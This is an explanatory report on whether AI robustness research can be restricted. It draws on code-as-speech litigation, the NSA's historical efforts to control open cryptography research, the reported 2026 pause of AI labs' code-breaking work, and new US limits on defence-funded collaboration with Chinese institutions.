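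The best-known case on this question began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he would need a licence to publish the paper describing the method, the source code (less than four printed pages), or a set of instructions that put the code into English. After Bernstein sued, the department exempted the paper but not the code or the instructions.

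In *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit appeal judges found that the licensing rules, by then in the EAR, were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. The government had argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. The majority replied that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Publishing code also lets other researchers test the method.

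The majority also objected to the procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. A licensing scheme with short deadlines, prompt review by a judge and the burden of proof on the government might have fared better.

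Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption code is mainly a tool because most people who receive it want to run it rather than read it, and that the rules applied to encryption hardware too. The majority called its ruling narrow and said that much software is not expressive. The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so it isn't binding precedent.

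The question is now before the Supreme Court. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) concerned a company that wanted to distribute files for 3D-printed guns. The court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company hadn't shown its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), from a University of Richmond law journal, reports that the court created a five-factor test for deciding such cases.

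In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected without further evidence of expression, arguing that the appeals courts disagree on the question. In September, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Court had told New Jersey to respond.

The code for a robustness test would probably have a better claim than a gun file, especially if it accompanied a paper and other researchers read it to check the method. A packaged tool that most users install and run without reading is closer to Judge Nelson's description. A trained model's parameters have an even weaker claim, because hardly anyone can read them as an expression of ideas. These arguments would help the government engineer little, because Bernstein was a private researcher publishing his own work and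 the test procedure belongs to the Pentagon.

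## The fight over open cryptography research, then and in 2026

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit came late in a long dispute between academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. The agency feared in the 1970s that open research would help other countries make better codes, and in late 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to pause research that could help break codes. Both episodes are possible precedents for restricting AI assurance research.

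### Letters, secrecy orders and grants

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The sender secretly chooses 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and announces the remainder, 8. The receiver secretly chooses 15 and announces the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each then raises the other's announced number to the power of their own secret number and divides by 23 again:

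- sender: 19⁶ leaves a remainder of 2
- receiver: 8¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 2

The key is 2, which neither of them announced. An eavesdropper could quickly find these secret numbers by trial and error, but there would be far too many to try if they were hundreds of digits long.

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen secret material. But it still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

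In July 1977 an engineer named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that articles on encryption might break the arms-export rules. The institute had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on more of it. Meyer's letter gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

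Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university couldn't go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought a professor could withstand a long court case better than a student could, so at the symposium that October, Hellman presented two students' work while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

The same month, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device that George Davida, one of its professors, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons and didn't say how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. After protests, the office withdrew the order in June 1978.

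The NSA also tried to influence research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but kept the right to ignore its advice. In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. He thought publishing the likely results openly would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. Stanford Magazine reports that Adleman feared the NSA would classify his work.

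The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different terms because it thought this wording was unnecessary. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

The NSA had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, a cipher that later protected much of the internet. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". If expert code-breakers could miss RSA, an official reading a proposal on image recognition would probably struggle to predict which results would help a rival's drones.

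### The agency's fears and the voluntary scheme

Wallerstein lists three military reasons for the NSA's concern: foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency couldn't break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already used, or learn something that endangered American codes. The corresponding worries about the drone are that a rival could make its own recogniser harder to fool, find out that it was unreliable, or learn how to fool the American one.

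The agency also had reason to fear sudden breakthroughs in published research because they could shorten the life of equipment that would take years to replace. Some American coding machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030. But Wallerstein acknowledges that businesses needed strong codes against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

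Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress and the Carter administration were not interested. In 1980 a study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel began looking for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain any proposed change as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, and they would be free to ignore the result.

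Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Authors who expected trouble may not have submitted their papers, however. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through and do serious damage, and it expected that risk to grow as more people entered the field. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

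The NSA had more success with standards. It tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in a proposed national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so losing eight bits made searching all the keys 256 times faster. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Declassified documents have since shown that his denial was misleading at best.

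Decades later, Inman said that publication had done less harm than he feared because foreign governments had adopted the new codes much more slowly than he expected. According to Hellman, even people who used strong codes often made mistakes that let intelligence agencies read their messages. Cryptography is probably easier to learn from a paper than weapons testing is, but its users still needed practice.

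Inman also said that, if he could do it again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He pointed to the theft of design material for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak private security could do. Hellman had regrets too. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but that ego had driven him more than concern for what was right.

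### What the Soviet Union gained from open science

A US National Academies panel led by the physicist Dale Corson studied the wider question in 1982. Six members with the highest security clearances met intelligence officials twice. One senior official had publicly estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 70% of the militarily useful technology that came from the West. According to *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982), legal purchases and open publications accounted for most of the rest, and exchanges of scientists for very little.

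The estimate does not separate publications from purchases. The intelligence services collected open material too, so their 70% may include some of what the Soviet military learned by reading. Deutch and colleagues also admit that American intelligence had not specifically studied open communication, because it gave priority to larger losses. None of the serious losses that investigators had traced came from a university or open scientific communication.

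Their evidence about visitors was better. A government committee screened proposed exchanges and formally reviewed about 7% of them. It judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2% of all the exchanges, posed significant problems. Some visitors abused their status, for instance by studying subjects outside their agreed field, but the subpanel found little evidence of serious consequences. American participants also brought back significant information about Soviet military technology.

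The Soviet Union employed perhaps 100,000 people to sift and distribute unclassified Western technical material. The subpanel doubted that this effort sped up the transfer of technology, but it had seen no meaningful intelligence on how well the material reached military engineers. Even with classified sources, the Corson panel therefore knew much more about what material was available to the Soviet Union than about what effect it had.

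The full panel reported in National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that universities and open scientific communication had caused very little of the damaging transfer. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four criteria. The right-hand column applies them to the university's test of image recognisers, with China in place of the Soviet Union:

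| Criterion | Does the test meet it? |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing fast and soon finds uses | Yes |
| It has direct military applications, or is dual-use and involves production techniques | Yes |
| Transfer would soon give the rival a significant military benefit | Doubtful; the rival also needs data, engineers and a test office that can reject a weapon |
| Only the United States has it, or other sources are friendly and equally secure | Probably not; China publishes more papers in this field |

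The test fails at least one criterion, so the panel would probably not have restricted it. Even where a technology met all four criteria, the panel wanted classification only if research would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. In the remaining grey area, a contract could keep citizens of certain countries off a project, or give the government 60 days to suggest changes to a paper, though the university would still decide whether to publish.

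Three years later, President Reagan issued Directive 189, which adopted the panel's central idea and left fundamental research open unless the government classified it. The directive did not include the panel's grey area.

The National Academies panel's findings about the Soviet Union may not hold for China. The panel was reassured partly because it seriously doubted that Soviet forces could soon put open science to direct military use. Chinese laboratories can reproduce the latest AI research and often lead it. The panel was also most concerned about the know-how that visitors gained through long participation in American projects, which is a better argument for restricting joint work than for restricting papers.

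### The pause of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic openly published two cryptographic attacks that it had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and attacks could show which of the new systems deserved confidence.

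The companies treated later discoveries differently. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but said it posed no immediate threat.

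In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause.

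The evidence for the pause comes mainly from anonymous sources. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused as well. Reuters' two sources said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Geo News (2026), in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

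Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering further rules that might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

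The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies while advancing research that improves national security. The statement does not settle whether the agency had asked for a pause in one kind of research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm a pause either, but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results.

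### Goldwasser's case against slowing

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against slowing cryptography research, though she accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosing a discovery while others repair their systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed, and no government can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. The joint statement endorses her point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

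A pause does have one advantage over secrecy, because spies can't steal the results of research nobody has done. They might still steal results that a company has kept secret. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared this kind of theft by China.

The harm from a pause depends on what the companies stop studying. The NSA has already advised owners to replace older codes, so finding another weakness in one may add little urgency to replace it. Finding attacks on the post-quantum replacements is more valuable, because a fault would be easier to fix before everyone has adopted them. A pause on both kinds of work would protect secrets about the old codes but reduce confidence in the new ones.

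One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to code-breaking and Chinese researchers kept working, the delay would use up about two thirds of the American lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the American companies' models kept improving and the work could go faster when it resumed.

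### How well the comparison fits AI robustness

Cryptography suited voluntary review unusually well in 1982. Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and could judge the papers, few of which caused problems. The Corson panel thought voluntary review was unlikely to suit other fields.

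AI robustness is a far larger field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures imply about 5,500 papers a year on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024, of which about 1,000 had an author in the United States. Nine or ten full-time specialists could review those 1,000 if each paper took two days, and AI could reduce the work. But more than four fifths of the papers had no author in the United States, and an American review scheme would have little control over them.

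Judging the papers would be harder than reading them. VandeHei reports that the NSA may be the only federal agency able to attack the most advanced models. But the NSA doesn't buy drones or test their recognisers. The Pentagon's weapon testers test them, and they say they lack expertise in AI. They would also have to guess how a published attack would perform on other models. A break in a cipher's mathematics can affect every system that uses the cipher, whereas one camouflage decal's success rate ranged from almost zero to 60% across models.

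The handful of AI laboratories is much more like the cryptography field of 1982, with few enough organisations that the NSA can talk to all of them. The laboratories may also comply more readily than professors did, because companies don't depend on publication for their reputation and already keep many results secret. But they don't control the field. Chinese developers are only months behind, and people outside the laboratories can use AI models to look for the same weaknesses. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

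Private restraint is also harder for outsiders to check. Meyer's letter became public within months, and Hellman found that academics could win the argument as long as it was public. By VandeHei's account, the companies and the government kept their discussions secret from the summer of 2026 until late that year. Companies might agree just as quietly to withhold a robustness test, and testers at home would not know it existed.

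The two disputes concern different kinds of knowledge. In the 1970s the NSA mainly wanted to stop strong codes from spreading, which is like keeping good tests and training methods from a rival. Its former director later thought that strong codes should have spread faster at home. In 2026 the agency wanted to stop attacks from spreading, which is closer to withholding a paint pattern that defeats American recognisers. The recent dispute therefore gives some support for delaying publication of a specific attack on a system in use, but little for restricting general research on testing.

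The NSA's warning of 2 December also shared assurance knowledge with rivals. Any foreign government could learn from it that some of its own codes might be weak, which was one of the things the agency had wanted to prevent in the 1970s. The agency published the warning anyway because American systems needed the same repair. An air force that finds a fault in its own recogniser has less reason to disclose it publicly, unless many civilian systems at home use the same model.

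## How the United States is tightening control of defence-funded research

The NSA's reported request to AI companies would have stopped some research altogether. Since late 2025, new US government rules for defence-funded university research have instead mostly limited whom American researchers can work with, leaving them free to publish. A professor with a Pentagon grant can still put a robustness test online, where an engineer serving China's air force can download it. But without a waiver, the professor can't use the grant to develop the next version with a colleague at Harbin Institute of Technology.

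### What Congress dropped and what it kept

The House of Representatives wanted to include a stricter law, the SAFE Research Act, in the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The act would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with "hostile foreign entities". The American Physical Society and university groups opposed it, arguing that its far-reaching effects would hinder American research. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that negotiators left the act out of the final text in December 2025.

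They also cut two related proposals. A Senate provision would have stopped universities with Pentagon-funded research from signing contracts with foreign entities of concern. A House provision would have kept lead researchers on defence projects from working with such entities for three years.

Congress extended a narrower limit for one year. It bars the Pentagon from funding a university specifically to do fundamental research with an institution on the 1286 List, which names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to research it funds. In the same bill, Congress told the Pentagon to set up at least one AI research institute at a university, so more AI research may come under the limit.

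### The Pentagon's rules

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a memo on research security. In *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the department lists the memo's main steps, including a ban on research awards to companies it has identified as Chinese military companies, a shared database of risk reviews, and more spot checks.

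The House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended several of these steps after counting Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors. According to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026), the memo also ordered an assessment of the damage in some of the committee's cases. If the Pentagon publishes the results, they could show whether joint research has helped China's military.

The Department of War (2026) set out the exact rules in a decision matrix for officials who review research proposals. The matrix extends the ban on joint research from the 1286 List to 13 lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. It also bars the use of a listed institution's equipment. It doesn't define equipment, so it is unclear whether testing an open-weight model from a listed Chinese company would break the rule.

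Suppose the professor applies for money to build a new test for image recognisers. The result depends on the professor's contacts:

- If the proposal includes joint work with an engineer at Beihang University, which is on the 1286 List, officials can't fund it unless a senior official grants a waiver on national security grounds.
- If the professor has held a post at a listed institution in the past five years, or written a paper with someone there, officials must require steps to reduce the risk. They are not supposed to reject the proposal because of the joint paper.
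- If the professor's foreign contacts raise none of the concerns in the matrix, officials require nothing.

The matrix is more lenient towards former students than towards former staff. Someone who only studied at Beihang doesn't count as affiliated with it, but someone who did postdoctoral research there does. The matrix doesn't restrict publication, and it uses Directive 189's definition of fundamental research.

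### The National Science Foundation's planned ban

The NSF announced a similar ban on 8 July 2026, covering institutions on 12 government lists (Ohio State University, *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*). The agency had previously approved collaborations case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

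The NSF plans to go further than the Pentagon by barring senior researchers from holding any post at a listed institution, or accepting research support from one, during an award. Researchers and their universities will have to certify that they comply. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a law firm's note, warns that a knowingly false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act. The NSF's letter didn't define collaboration, so Steptoe advises universities to review joint publications, visiting scholars and data sharing as well as joint projects.

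The NSF planned to introduce the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. It had started applying some of the restrictions before full implementation, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*.

### The July list and the August audits

On 23 July the Pentagon published a new 1286 List of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, MeriTalk reported. It includes military institutions such as the National University of Defense Technology, but also Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's leading general universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong matters more to AI robustness than most of the military academies on the list, because it publishes so much on adversarial machine learning. Zhejiang University, which took part in the camouflage trial on a full-size Audi, is not on the 1286 List, though it could be on one of the other lists.

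A more surprising entry is Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose deputy director, Xiao Qian, has called for US-China exchanges on military AI safety. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* warns researchers that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may harm their eligibility for federal funding. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to meet the centre's scholars, but an American who studies AI testing on a Pentagon grant might still turn down an invitation to an unofficial dialogue.

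On 17 August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties to listed institutions and to successors of the Confucius Institutes, Chinese-sponsored centres for language and culture. It told the universities to end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August to remain eligible for federal research funding. The 30 ranged from MIT and Berkeley to Drake University in Iowa, and officials did not explain the choice, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*.

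The Pentagon announced in October that all 30 had dealt with the ties it was worried about. Accounts of what they ended differ:

- *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary and involving institutions not on the list.
- The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release named after the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, describes more than 80 ended collaborations with Chinese entities of concern.
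- The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) refers to 80 relationships that universities had ended or would end.

The average is about three per university. None of these accounts breaks the total down by type, so a student exchange might count as much as a joint laboratory.

### The bills still before Congress

Moolenaar wants to extend the Pentagon's approach to the whole government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), known as the SIRA Act, would bar researchers from using any federal award to collaborate with listed institutions or people associated with them. Agencies could grant waivers but would have to explain each one to Congress within 30 days. Moolenaar introduced the bill on 19 May, and the House referred it to its science committee. A Senate version dates from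 14 May. On 19 October, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The 2027 defence bill was also unfinished in mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The existing legal limit on joint research applies only to fiscal 2026 funding, so Congress would need to renew it. The ban in the Pentagon's January memo isn't tied to a single year's funding.

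Moolenaar has also asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the 1286 List, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026). These 134 additions would more than double the list. He also asked the Pentagon to bar from Pentagon-funded research anyone with money from the China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese students to study abroad. That would remove some Chinese doctoral students from American laboratories, whereas the current rules mainly concern senior researchers and outside partners.

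### Contact or papers?

The table sets out what the main measures restrict. The 1286 List has no row because it only determines which institutions they cover.

| Measure | Funding | Joint papers | Posts and visits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon rules, 2026 | No money for research with listed institutions | Past papers require precautions | Recent posts require precautions | No restriction |
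| NSF ban, planned for fiscal 2027 | No money for research with listed institutions | Unclear | Senior researchers may not hold posts at listed institutions | No restriction announced |
| Audits, August 2026 | Future funding depends on compliance | No specific rule announced | Universities must end problematic partnerships | No restriction |
| SIRA Act, not passed | No federal money for collaboration | Banned within a funded project | Exchanges and joint supervision banned within a funded project | Not mentioned, but see below |

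The measures now in force therefore restrict contact between researchers much more than access to published work. A Chinese tester can still get the professor's paper and code, but can't spend a year working on the grant and learning why the first ten versions of the test gave misleading results. If rivals most need that experience, the rules restrict the right thing.

The SIRA Act comes closest to restricting papers. It defines collaboration to include co-authorship and the "exchange of research results", including access to datasets and software. Export law lets a professor email unpublished code from fundamental research to a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong, but under the SIRA Act the same email would probably be an illegal use of the professor's grant. Posting the code on a public website also gives Shanghai Jiao Tong access to it, and the bill has no explicit exception for publication.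 A public website could hardly be called a collaboration with one university, but a reply to a Beihang student's bug report would be harder to classify. The White House science office would have to issue guidance on such questions.

Less contact can also mean fewer papers, because researchers who no longer work together won't write joint ones. But some contact will continue, since American and Chinese researchers can still meet at conferences and the funding rules don't apply to an American AI company that pays for its own research.

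### The case for the measures

Moolenaar mainly argues that taxpayers shouldn't pay for research with institutions that the government has identified as security risks. This argument is strong if the lists are accurate, because researchers who want to work with a listed university can still look for private money. A single standard could also be simpler for universities than a different one for each agency, which the NSF gives as one reason for copying the Pentagon.

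In October the committee published a report answering its critics, along with more than 700 pages of records from investigations by the NSF's inspector general. The Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) says the records show undisclosed posts at foreign institutions, payments from Chinese ones, and repeated failures to tell funding agencies about them. This is good evidence against relying on universities to police themselves, but much weaker evidence that the research helped China's armed forces, because a professor can hide a second salary without passing on anything of military value.

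### The objections

The American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, objected to how the Pentagon announced the audits. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, said the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, according to *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026). She said the council had helped the government create the first version of the list, and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that the Pentagon would now blame universities for ties that predated the list.

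The Pentagon's matrix gives some grounds for that worry. Officials compare the past five years of a researcher's contacts with the lists as they stand on the day of the review. A paper the professor wrote with someone at Fudan in 2023 now requires precautions, although Fudan joined the list only in July 2026. Under the matrix, officials should not reject a proposal over co-authorship, but the professor still has to deal with a problem he or she could not have foreseen.

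This also gives researchers a reason to avoid unlisted universities. In China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, expects American universities to become more cautious about Chinese partners in general because the Pentagon might list them later. The precautionary terminations in October suggest that some already have.

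Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked in the same article whether the aim was to prevent particular military uses, slow Chinese science or simply reduce contact. Ending three partnerships per university might be a success if the aim is less contact, but it would not show whether Chinese weapons had become harder to build. Both men thought that the restrictions were unlikely to stop China's progress and that American scientists would lose access to important research. That loss could be substantial in adversarial machine learning, where China publishes more papers than the United States.

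The Chinese government objects on broader grounds. Its commerce ministry accused Washington of continuing to "politicize, weaponize and instrumentalize" scientific cooperation, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. The Chinese embassy told the Associated Press that the United States should abandon its "Cold War mentality". Neither statement addresses the listed universities' work for the armed forces, which is what concerns the Pentagon. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (2026) predicts that Americans will generally become less willing to work with China, much as Simon does.

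### Effects on AI robustness research

These accounts contain no evidence of effects on AI robustness or safety research in particular, such as figures for joint robustness papers that researchers abandoned, grants they declined or people who left the field. The closest is China Daily's report that some American universities, which it doesn't name, have told staff to be more careful and have begun screening co-authorships and informal exchanges more strictly. These measures apply to every subject.

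A count of joint papers would also show little this early, because papers that appear in late 2026 often come from work that began before the rules. A later count would need a comparison group. Suppose American researchers write 100 robustness papers a year with newly listed universities and 100 with similar unlisted ones. If the numbers fall to 50 and 80, the listing probably accounts for about 30 of the 50 lost papers, and something else, such as worsening relations, for the other 20. But if the list also deterred researchers from working with unlisted universities, its effect would be larger than 30 papers.

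A count of joint papers should include those that don't acknowledge Pentagon money, because the authors might keep working together with other funding. Tracking citations as well would help show whether researchers at listed universities still read American work. If joint papers became rare but these researchers cited new American robustness research as often as before, they would have lost their American partners but kept their access to the results.
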